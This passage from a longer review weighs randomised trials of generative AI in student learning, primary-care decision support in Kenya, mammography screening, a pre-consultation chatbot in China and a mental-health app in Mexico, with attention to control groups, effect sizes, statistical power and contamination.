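The students in Turkey and those at the 19 universities differed in age, subject and software, so comparing the two trials can't explain why one found a loss and the other a gain. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, looked more closely at how individual students used an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay on it. A random half could use AI and had a ChatGPT account open, while the rest could use the web without AI. Everyone then took a short test without any resources, and about a week later a longer one that they hadn't been told to expect, along with a second essay.

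Students with access to AI scored 0.28 SD higher on the immediate test. A week later they were 0.21 SD ahead (p = 0.068), with an interval from about −0.01 to 0.44 that just includes zero. These are intention-to-treat effects, so they include the students with the ChatGPT account who didn't use it, about a third of that group. The complier effect on the immediate test was about 0.41 SD.

An unassisted test works only if students follow the rules, and some in the AI group apparently didn't. Students in that group were almost ten percentage points more likely than the control group to admit breaking the rules during the first test. Excluding everyone who admitted it reduces the immediate gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the result from a week later doesn't have this problem, though it is less certain statistically.

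Contractor and Reyes explain the gain with a model of a student who divides effort between reading and writing, and who cares about two things:

payoff = a × knowledge + b × essay quality − cost of effort

*a* and *b* stand for how much the student values each. Without AI, reading and writing both add to the student's knowledge, which improves the essay. So even a student who cares only about the essay learns something.

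AI changes this in two ways. If the student uses it as a tutor, each minute of reading yields more knowledge, so reading is more worthwhile. If the student delegates the essay to the AI, the essay's quality no longer depends on the student's effort, so effort benefits the student only through *a*. A student with a low *a* then does very little. In the model, students delegate when the AI's essay is good enough compared with their own, and students who value knowledge more delegate only if the AI's essay is better still. More students will therefore delegate as AI writing improves.

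In the experiment, each correct test answer earned a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes, so students were directly rewarded for knowing the material. Ordinary homework usually has no such reward, and students may delegate it to AI more often.

The ChatGPT logs fit the model. Of the students who used the AI, 61% only worked with it, mainly asking for explanations; 9% only had it do the work; and 27% did both. Students who delegated wrote essays 1.5 SD better than the control group's with the AI, but 0.14 SD worse a week later without it. Students who asked for explanations wrote first essays about as good as the control group's, but did 0.24 SD better on the later test. However, 9% of the users is only about six people, and the students chose how to use the AI, so those who delegated may have been less interested in the topic to begin with.

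### Steering students towards tutoring

A stronger test randomly steers students towards one way of using the AI. *Guiding College Students' AI use Improves Learning*, by Sebastian Gallegos for J-PAL, describes two experiments in an econometrics course at a Chilean university that had its own AI assistant. Before the midterm, a random group of students received three emails encouraging them to use the assistant. They used it more, but their marks didn't improve. Before the final exam, a random group received emails on how to use it as a tutor, for example by asking for practice questions or for one step at a time. This group scored 0.22 SD higher, mostly on questions that required written reasoning. All students could use the assistant throughout, so the difference came from how they used it.

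Attempts to build this guidance into the experiment or the software have had mixed success. Four of the trials that Contractor and Reyes reviewed compared a plain chatbot and a guided version with no AI at all. The effects below are on unassisted tests, in SD:

| Trial | Students | Plain chatbot | Guided version |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Turkey | 839 | −0.19 | −0.01 |
| Java programming, Munich | 275 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
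| Esperanto, Nottingham | 572 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
| Construction engineering | 95 | 0.09 | 0.86 |

The guided version did better in two trials and slightly worse in the other two. In Nottingham, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into ChatGPT, but it didn't raise their exam scores. The large gain in construction engineering came from the smallest trial, which had only about 30 students in each of its three groups. Hints clearly prevented a loss in Turkey, but a developer can't assume that a chatbot that withholds answers will teach more than one that gives them.

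Across all 14 trials in the review, including those with only one kind of AI, the average effect was 0.19 SD (interval 0.08 to 0.29). To qualify, a trial needed random assignment, an unassisted test, a control group without AI and at least 50 students. The average is good evidence that AI often helps students learn in the kinds of settings researchers create, but it is a poor predictor of the effect at any one school. Individual results range from −0.19 to 0.86, and several of the larger gains come from trials with fewer than 200 medical or dental students.

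*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a wider review of university studies, does little to explain the spread in results. It found no statistically significant difference by subject, length of use, type of test or version of ChatGPT. Either these factors matter less than expected, or the studies differ in too many ways at once for such a comparison to detect their effects.

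### Compared with a human tutor, a search engine or other software

The review left out trials that compared AI with another form of help, a choice schools often face. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and the learning company Eedi, 2025) compared an AI tutor with human tutors in a trial of 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. The pupils worked through short units on Eedi's mathematics website. When they got the first question in a unit wrong, they received either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. The website randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. Pupils then retried the question and later moved on to the next topic, whose first question served as an unassisted test.

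| Help after a mistake | Correct on second try | Correct on next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with human supervision | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Pupils helped by human tutors outscored those given hints by 26 percentage points on the second try, but by less than five points on the next topic. As in the Turkish trial, pupils' performance right after getting help overstated how much they had learned.

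LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 points on the next topic, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so the trial doesn't establish that LearnLM was better. Human tutors also checked every message before pupils saw it and changed about a quarter of them, often because the AI kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. So a tutor working with LearnLM is probably about as good as a tutor working alone, and may be better. If such a tutor can also handle several pupils at once, as most tutors in the trial thought, that would be a real gain for schools. The trial didn't test how pupils would fare with LearnLM and no supervisor.

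OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial of ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students through problems step by step. More than 300 college students prepared for exams in microeconomics and neuroscience, some with study mode and others with resources such as Google and YouTube, with AI summaries switched off. In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher. In neuroscience, the two groups' results were indistinguishable, and OpenAI says technical problems had reduced some students' study time. OpenAI published these early results without confidence intervals while it was still analysing the data. A positive result in one of two subjects is encouraging but limited evidence. OpenAI has since turned to a longer study with nearly 20,000 students in Estonia.

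AI looks less impressive beside good educational software, which existed long before chatbots. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Randomly chosen pupils spent their existing remedial mathematics sessions on Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about what earlier research found for Khan Academy without AI.

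Khanmigo coached pupils instead of giving answers, but most pupils made little use of it. The median pupil sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Many messages were just an answer or a click on a suggested prompt. Withholding answers removes the temptation to delegate the work, but it may also leave many pupils with no reason to open the chat.

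*Putting AI to the Test* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 8,647 primary pupils in 315 classes in rural China to practice software that used AI to personalize exercises, to similar software without personalization, or to other educational activities. The AI software brought no significant improvement, and the trial was large enough to rule out all but trivial gains. Pupils in the middle third may even have done slightly worse than with the version without personalization. The software was not a chatbot, so the result is weak evidence about ChatGPT, but it does count against the common assumption that personalizing lessons will by itself help pupils learn more.

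A control group that carries on as usual can be difficult to keep in a trial. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports on Medly, an AI tutoring platform for GCSE science, the exams that British pupils take at about 16. Pupils with Medly scored 0.33 SD higher than those who revised in their usual way (interval 0.18 to 0.48). But only 644 of the 929 pupils who took the first test also took the second. The control group lost 33.2% of its pupils and the Medly group 27.7%.

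Medly may have kept some pupils in the trial who would otherwise have dropped out. To account for the gap in dropout rates, they would have to make up about 7.6% of the Medly pupils who took the second test. Under the pessimistic assumption that they were also the top scorers in that group, a rough calculation that treats scores as following a bell curve shows that removing them would cut Medly's gain by about half, to about 0.18 SD.

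### Time spent learning

AI can change how long students study as well as how much they learn per hour. *Isolating the "Tech" from EdTech* (Ma, Fairlie and colleagues, 2024) points out that programmes built around learning software often include extra study time and adult help, which may explain part of their success. This also applies to some AI trials. In Nigeria, secondary pupils who practised English with a chatbot scored 0.24 SD higher on an unassisted test. But they had attended twelve 90-minute after-school sessions with teachers present, and 18 extra hours of English would probably have helped whatever materials they used.

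A trial in Sierra Leone avoided most of this problem by using the AI in ordinary lessons. According to Contractor and Reyes, 48 mathematics classes either used Google's Gemini in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks or continued as before. The classes with Gemini scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test taken without the AI.

Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same time limit in their experiment, and students with AI spent as long on the task as those without. This isolates AI's effect on learning per hour, but it doesn't account for students using AI to finish sooner, as many want to. In the Nottingham trial, students with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions. If learning adds up over time, a student who learns 20% more per hour but studies for half as long would learn less overall.

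The most worrying evidence on effects over time comes from a study without random assignment. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 secondary pupils in a Chinese county for up to 30 months. A survey in June 2025 asked the pupils when they had first used generative AI. The study then compared changes in the scores of pupils who had started using it with changes in the scores of those who never had. After six months of use, homework scores were 18% higher and each assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%. Scores on the entrance exams for high school and college also fell, by 24% and 18%, though the full loss took about two years to appear.

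About 81% of the AI users finished their homework faster than the fastest pupils without AI, which suggests that they were copying. The losses were concentrated among these users. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users had similar exam scores to them. This fits the distinction between using AI as a tutor and delegating the work to it.

The size of the loss is harder to believe. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 SD, or about half that when measured against the spread of scores in a single subject. Even the smaller figure is more than three times the loss in Turkey. The method is again difference-in-differences, but here no lottery decided who started using AI. A pupil may turn to a chatbot because school is going badly, or may lose interest in schoolwork and start copying at the same time. In both cases, the estimated effect of AI includes some decline that would have happened anyway.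 Pupils also reported their own starting dates, although teachers had told them to look up when they had registered their accounts.

Strömberg and colleagues argue that short trials underestimate the harm because losses build up. That is plausible, since a pupil who never learned fractions will struggle with algebra. But pupils and teachers may also adapt, as the researchers' own estimates suggest. The estimated loss after five months of use fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by mid-2025.

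### Effects that no trial has measured

No trial has yet settled that dispute. The Tennessee trial lasted two years, but it tested a tutor that pupils seldom used and that wouldn't do their homework. No researcher has randomly varied students' everyday use of general chatbots and followed the students for years. This would be difficult because most students already use chatbots, and a control group would have to stop.

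Researchers also don't know how long the gains last after students stop using the AI. Contractor and Reyes retested students after a week, which is longer than most researchers wait. Li and colleagues tested students at the end of the course and observed few classes that used their tools for a second term. No trial has shown whether students who learned statistics with an AI tutor do better in the next course or earn more later.

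The trials also cover few subjects. Most are in mathematics, programming, languages or medicine, but the Chinese study found its largest losses in politics and geography. Pupils learn those subjects partly by working out arguments on paper, and a chatbot can write those arguments in seconds.

Researchers could answer some of these questions cheaply by following up on trials they have already run. Oreopoulos and Low could compare the Tennessee groups' grades in high school, provided the control pupils haven't received Khanmigo by then.

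## Clinical trials that measure both decisions and patient outcomes

An AI system that advises clinicians affects patients through the clinicians' decisions. Researchers can measure whether the AI improves those decisions, whether patients recover, or both. Two studies tested nearly the same AI tool at Penda Health, a network of affordable clinics in and around Nairobi. In the first, clinicians with AI made fewer errors. In the second, they again wrote better notes and treatment plans, but their patients were not detectably better off.

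### One tool, two studies

Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete an internship and treat almost every kind of illness, often with no specialist to consult. The tool, AI Consult, checks their work as they fill in the patient's electronic record. Each time they finish an important field, the software sends the record to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a color and, where needed, advice. Green means no concerns, yellow marks advice the clinician can open or ignore, and red opens a pop-up the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

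*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the first study. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper. From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians graded the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the AI. After a month of getting used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that graders found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% with it.

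Penda also telephoned patients eight days after their visit, but only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the control group did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) used patients' recovery as its main outcome. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the AI tool, and analyzed outcomes for 9,347 patients. A patient counted as a treatment failure if, within 14 days, they came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as failures. Neither the callers nor the physicians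 knew which patients' clinicians had the tool. The physicians also graded 2,000 records.

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | Interval | Ratio that favors AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis recorded | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 | Above 1 |
| Comprehensive notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 | Above 1 |
| Appropriate treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 | Above 1 |
| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 | Below 1 |
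| Hospitalization or death | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 | Below 1 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half the treatment plans would have earned a good grade without AI, an odds ratio of 1.71 means that about 63% would earn one with it. The AI clearly improved the grades, since the first three intervals lie above 1, but the trial does not show that it helped patients, because the last two intervals include 1.

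### Better records or better care

In both studies, physicians graded what clinicians had written down. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the first study the typical note was about 600 characters long with AI and 490 without. If a clinician always examines a child's ears but records it only when prompted, the prompt raises the grade without improving the care.

The grades were also imprecise. When two physicians in the first study graded the same record, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance. Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models grade the records, and their grades showed larger reductions in treatment errors, of 22% and 19%. The researchers acknowledge that this may be because one AI model was grading notes that another had helped to shape.

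Researchers can avoid this problem by having someone who sees the patient judge the decisions. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used this design at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Clinic physicians examined and treated the same patients, then assessed both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The researchers also used laboratory tests as a further check.

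The Kenyan trial included some narrower measures of care, which did not improve along with the grades. With AI, clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients, compared with 79% without it. They started treatment for 17% of newly diagnosed hypertension patients with AI and 24% without. These groups of patients were small, so the trial could have missed real improvements. Still, the higher grade for treatment plans would be more persuasive if some particular treatment had visibly changed too.

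### More failures, but a ratio that favors the AI

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The raw failure rate was slightly higher in the AI group, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 corresponds to an estimated 23% reduction in the odds of failure. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw percentages.

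Random assignment had spread the two groups very unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without. The corresponding numbers were 329 and 24 at Kawangware, and 90 and 585 at Pipeline. If treatment also fails more often at some clinics because they serve sicker patients, the raw comparison between the two groups partly reflects differences between clinics.

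Here is an invented example with two clinics:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both together | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The AI cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the AI group has more failures overall because most of its patients attended the clinic where failure is common. An adjusted analysis shows the reduction because it compares patients within the same clinic.

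Something like this probably happened in Kenya. The adjustment also allowed for differences between individual clinicians, so a few busy clinicians with many failures may have contributed too. The adjusted ratio is the better estimate, but it rests on a statistical model fitted to about 12 failures per clinic. The model also pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so the fact that 14 of the 16 estimates favored the AI is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. InSight+ (2026) describes a reanalysis of four other trials run under everyday conditions, where sites often differ greatly in size. In three of them, the significant main result disappeared when the researchers used a simpler method.

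### From alert to patient

A red alert helps a patient only if the AI gives sound advice, the clinician acts on it, and that action affects the illness. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial to see which of these conditions they met.

| Finding | Number out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
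| Clinician followed all of the advice | 195 |
| Clinician followed part of it | 573 |
| Clinician followed none of it | 232 |
| Panel judged the clinician's response unjustified | 716 |

The advice was usually sound, but clinicians did not usually follow all of it. They ignored it altogether in only 232 cases, so they had acted on some of it in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the benefit shrinks along the way. Of 1,000 patients, about 20 would have a treatment failure without AI. Suppose a better decision in the clinic could prevent half of those failures, the AI spots the problem in 60% of these cases, its advice is sound 92% of the time, and clinicians act on it adequately half the time. The number of failures prevented is then:

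20 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.92 × 0.5 ≈ 2.8

Failure would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%, or to about 1.4% if clinicians always acted on the advice. Only the 92% comes from the trial, but with any plausible figures, a tool that is right nearly every time can still have only a small effect on patients.

Penda had learned in the first study that clinicians don't act on alerts just because they see them. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether clinicians could see the alerts or the software only logged them. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the control group. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% in this period, up from 4% in the first month. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the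 tool, which makes their trial a better guide to ordinary use but may have weakened the effect.

In the first study, one patient in each group died after the AI had raised red alerts. In the control group, the clinician couldn't see the alerts. The patient in the AI group was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and the AI recommended giving oxygen. This was early in the study, when alerts did not always appear on screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw the ones for this infant.

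Clinicians can also fail to use a tool at all. In a trial of an AI stethoscope, clinicians used the device less over time as they found it hard to fit into their work. After adjusting for which patients clinicians had examined with it, the researchers found 2.33 times as many cases of heart failure detected with the device. But StatsChat (2026) notes that this analysis compares patients who seem similar rather than the randomized groups.

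Following advice more often is an improvement only if the advice is good. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu and several of the same colleagues reviewed 1,469 records from mid-2024, when Penda used an earlier version of the tool. The AI made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final record. In 118 visits, a risk in the clinician's original notes had fully disappeared from the final version.

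### Why the trial was too small

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that offers advice. Their adjusted estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, or a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p₁* to *p₂* at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs this many patients in each group:

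n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800

That makes 21,600 patients in all, if each patient's result is independent of the others'. In this trial it wasn't, because the researchers randomized clinicians. Patients of the same clinician tend to fare alike, since they share that clinician's skills and habits, so 90 patients of one clinician provide less information than 90 patients of 90 clinicians. Trials that randomize groups of people in this way are called *cluster-randomized*, and they need more patients by a factor called the design effect:

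design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of patients per clinician and *ρ* measures how alike one clinician's patients are, from 0 (no more alike than patients of different clinicians) to 1 (identical). The researchers assumed 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a *ρ* of only about 0.006. Even this small *ρ* raises the number of patients needed from 21,600 to 32,400. The researchers also allowed for a 10% loss of patients, which raises the number to 36,000. At 90 patients each, that would require 400 clinicians, and Penda employs just over 100.

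To solve the problem, the trial needed more clinicians, and therefore other clinic networks. Running it for longer would not have worked, because the design effect grows as each clinician sees more patients. With a *ρ* of 0.0056, 100 clinicians can never provide more information than about 17,800 independent patients would, however many patients they see.

The difficulty was the size of the effect the researchers had hoped for. Given their other assumptions, a trial with 9,347 patients had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%. The paper attributes the limited precision to a lower failure rate than expected, but the researchers had planned for 2% in the control group and observed 2.0%.

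### Contamination between the groups

Randomizing patients instead of clinicians would have avoided most of this penalty. But a clinician who learns something from the AI while treating one patient can then use it with a patient in the control group. When control patients receive some of the treatment, researchers call it *contamination*.

The first study gives reason to worry that clinicians carry what they learn from the AI's alerts from one patient to the next. Over its ten weeks, the share of visits in which the AI's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and hardly changed among the others. Those who saw the alerts may have learned better medicine, or they may have learned what to type to avoid them. Research on endoscopists has raised the opposite concern, that clinicians lose skills when AI helps them.

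Randomizing clinicians reduces contamination but does not eliminate it. Clinicians in the two groups worked in the same buildings and could talk about cases. One clinician in the first study said that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". In the trial, a configuration error briefly gave some control clinicians access to the tool, affecting 45 visits. The researchers also excluded 306 visits in which a patient saw clinicians from both groups. The trial began in the same network four days after the first study ended, so some control clinicians had probably just spent weeks using AI Consult.

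Contamination makes the groups' outcomes more alike. Suppose the AI lowers the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%, but a fifth of control patients get the same benefit through their clinicians. The control group's rate becomes 1.9%, the difference shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4 percentage points, and the trial needs about 50% more patients to detect it.

### Neither a benefit nor proof of safety

The trial's interval runs from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. A clinic could reasonably conclude that the AI is unlikely to cause many extra failures. The upper limit of the odds ratio, 1.08, is also within the 20% margin that Gommers and colleagues used for mammography.

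But Agweyu and colleagues did not set a margin beforehand, and contamination and ignored alerts both make a harmful tool look harmless. The study also lost 61 patients to follow-up in the AI group and 29 in the control group. This adds some doubt because the losses, though a tiny share of the sample, are sizable compared with the 102 and 94 failures.

The trial provides much less evidence about serious harm. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group went to hospital or died. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the AI might have prevented most of these events or nearly doubled them. The paper's abstract describes the AI's assistance as "safe", but finding no difference does not establish equal safety, as the paper's discussion also states.

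Trials of rare outcomes need to be very large because their statistical power depends mainly on the number of events. About 0.37% of control patients went to hospital or died. By the formula above, detecting a 25% reduction in that rate would take about 118,000 patients, before any increase to account for randomizing clinicians. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000. The researchers considered extending the trial to measure serious events but decided against it because of the cost and logistics.

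### Mammography, where the task is narrow

The Swedish mammography trial by Gommers and colleagues had 11 times as many participants as the Kenyan trial, but it recorded about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, slightly fewer than the treatment failures in Kenya. The confidence intervals for the two trials' main results are therefore about equally wide.

The Swedish result is easier to use, partly because the task is narrow. The AI scored each mammogram for risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. Every reading in the AI group included it, so clinicians leaving it unused was not a problem. The outcome is also closely tied to the decision, because a cancer that surfaces before the next screening round is one that the screening did not catch. A primary-care tool, by contrast, has to deal with fevers, rashes and high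 blood pressure, and no single disease can serve as the outcome measure for all of them.

The evidence needed to justify using an AI also depends on what it is compared with. With AI, one radiologist could often do the reading usually done by two, which cut the reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. A screening service benefits from that reduction as long as women's results are no worse, so a trial showing no harm is enough to justify using the AI. AI Consult gives a second opinion to a clinician who still does all the work, so a clinic has little reason to want it unless it benefits patients or saves money in some other way.

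It is less certain whether the women benefited. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The expert panel thinks the extra detections are a clinical benefit because most of the cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But per 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more detected cancers and only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. On those estimates, most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced before the next screening round. Finding them earlier may save lives, or make little difference if the next round would have caught them in time.

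The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75, compared with 89) and fewer larger ones (38, compared with 48). These differences favor the AI, but the researchers reported them descriptively, without statistical tests.

### A chatbot before the appointment

A trial can also succeed on every main outcome without measuring patients' health. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of PreA, a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and history, then writes the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial took place at two busy hospitals in western China, where many patients go straight to a specialist without a referral. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it. They could randomize individual patients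 because each report concerned one patient, whereas AI Consult checks everything a clinician does.

Consultations were 29% shorter (interval 23% to 35%) for patients who had used PreA alone than for the control group (3.1 compared with 4.4 minutes). On five-point scales, patients rated communication easier (4.0 compared with 3.4), and specialists rated the report far more useful for coordinating care (3.7 compared with 1.7). Patients did as well using PreA alone as using it with staff help, so a hospital could probably offer it without extra staff.

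The specialists' ratings are weak evidence of the chatbot's quality, because the control report contained only the patient's age and sex. Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, observes that almost any structured report would beat that. Patients also knew whether they had used PreA, which may have raised their ratings. Basu considers the shorter consultations the most solid result, since they come from computer records, but doubts that shortening already brief consultations is an improvement in itself.

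Patients also spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot before the consultation, which brought their total to 6.6 minutes, compared with 4.4 in the control group. The chatbot therefore saved specialists time but took up more of the patients' time. This may be worthwhile if patients can use the chatbot while they wait and if it lets the hospital see more people. Specialists in the trial did see 15% more patients per shift than similar colleagues outside it, but they were not randomly selected to take part.

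Tao and colleagues checked whether specialists were copying the AI. They trained a classifier to tell the notes of patients who had used PreA from those of patients who hadn't, and it did little better than guessing. They also found no significant difference between the two groups in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments. They take these results as evidence that specialists kept thinking for themselves. But the results also give no sign that PreA changed the care patients received, so any benefit to their health would have to come from something else, such as shorter queues or patients understanding their treatment better. The researchers did not measure recovery, repeat visits or diagnostic accuracy against an independent standard.

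### Whether better process must eventually help

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that improvements in the process of care may eventually add up to meaningful gains for patients. This is sensible, since patients with a correct diagnosis should do better on average than those with a wrong one, and a trial may miss a difference that is too small or appears too late. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, argues in the University of Birmingham announcement that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves, so even much better reasoning may barely change the average outcome.

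The two-week follow-up was also too short to show some benefits of better care. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. If she had sent him home and he had seemed well for 14 days, the visit would probably have counted as a success in the trial. Most of the benefit of treating high blood pressure takes years to appear, so the trial would have missed that too.

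The word "must" is still too strong, because the grades may partly reflect fuller notes, and the specific treatments the researchers checked did not improve. Education trials show that a large process gain can have no effect on the final outcome. In Turkey, pupils with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high in practice but no better in the exam.

In the first Kenyan study, 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate medicine later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients judge a visit partly by whether they got the medicine they expected. An AI that leads clinicians to prescribe fewer unnecessary antibiotics could therefore improve care even as it increases return visits, which count as treatment failures if the symptoms persist.

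Improvements in some steps of care are stronger evidence of patient benefit than improvements in others. If AI led clinicians to give oxygen to more infants who needed it, nobody would need a new trial to believe that this saved lives, because the benefit of oxygen is already well established. A higher average grade for treatment plans is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't show which treatments changed or for whom.

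A clinic may reasonably use a tool before anyone has proved that it benefits patients. AI Consult cost about four cents per patient in model fees. If it prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, that is $8 per failure prevented. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the model fees. However, this comparison leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the software, and the researchers did not decide to analyze spending until after the trial. A small chance of benefit could justify fees this low, provided the clinic keeps watching for harm.

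Researchers could learn more by choosing patients for whom the decision matters more. In a clinic for people with several chronic illnesses, for example, 10% of patients might have a treatment failure without AI. Detecting a one-quarter reduction in that rate would take about 6,000 patients instead of 32,400, assuming the same design effect. Researchers could also measure blood pressure or blood sugar after six months. Because every patient supplies a reading, a trial of ordinary size would detect even a modest average change. Trials of mental-health chatbots have the same advantage because researchers can score every participant's symptoms.

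## Trials that give people a chatbot for support, advice or company

Researchers disagree about whether talking to a chatbot makes people feel better. In some trials, people with a chatbot are clearly less depressed after a few weeks than people without one. In others, a month or even a year of access makes no detectable difference. The trials differ in many ways, but much of the disagreement may come from what the control group was given. A *waiting-list control* group gets nothing until the trial is over, while an *active control* group gets something else to do, such as reading books or talking to a chatbot about another topic.

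### Gains over a waiting list

Mindsurf is a commercial app based on cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and take up activities that lift their mood. It combines an AI chatbot with guided exercises, a mood diary and self-assessments. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports a trial with 1,964 Mexican women in at least mild distress, recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads. A randomly chosen half got the app immediately, and the rest got it after six months.

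Over those six months, women offered the app scored 0.29 SD better on an index of depression, anxiety, stress and well-being. Half of them had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of the control group. These are intention-to-treat effects, but 87% of the women offered the app downloaded it, so the effect on those who downloaded it because of the offer is only slightly larger, at about 0.33 SD. Women offered the app also slept about ten minutes longer a night and missed a little less work. Experts who forecast the results for the researchers predicted less than half the gain measured in the first two months.

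In a typical month of this trial, roughly 20% of women with the app saw a therapist, compared with 15% of the others. The increase came mainly from women with moderate or severe distress. Some people worry that such apps will have the opposite effect and keep users away from therapists. Only four women found a therapist through the app itself. Angelucci and colleagues suggest that milder symptoms made it easier to seek care, or made therapy more useful. Some women in the control group may also have put off therapy while they waited for the app.

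Severe depression was 27% less common with the app, and severe anxiety was 14% less common. The app therefore did not cause a net rise in severe cases, though it could have made some women worse while helping a larger number.

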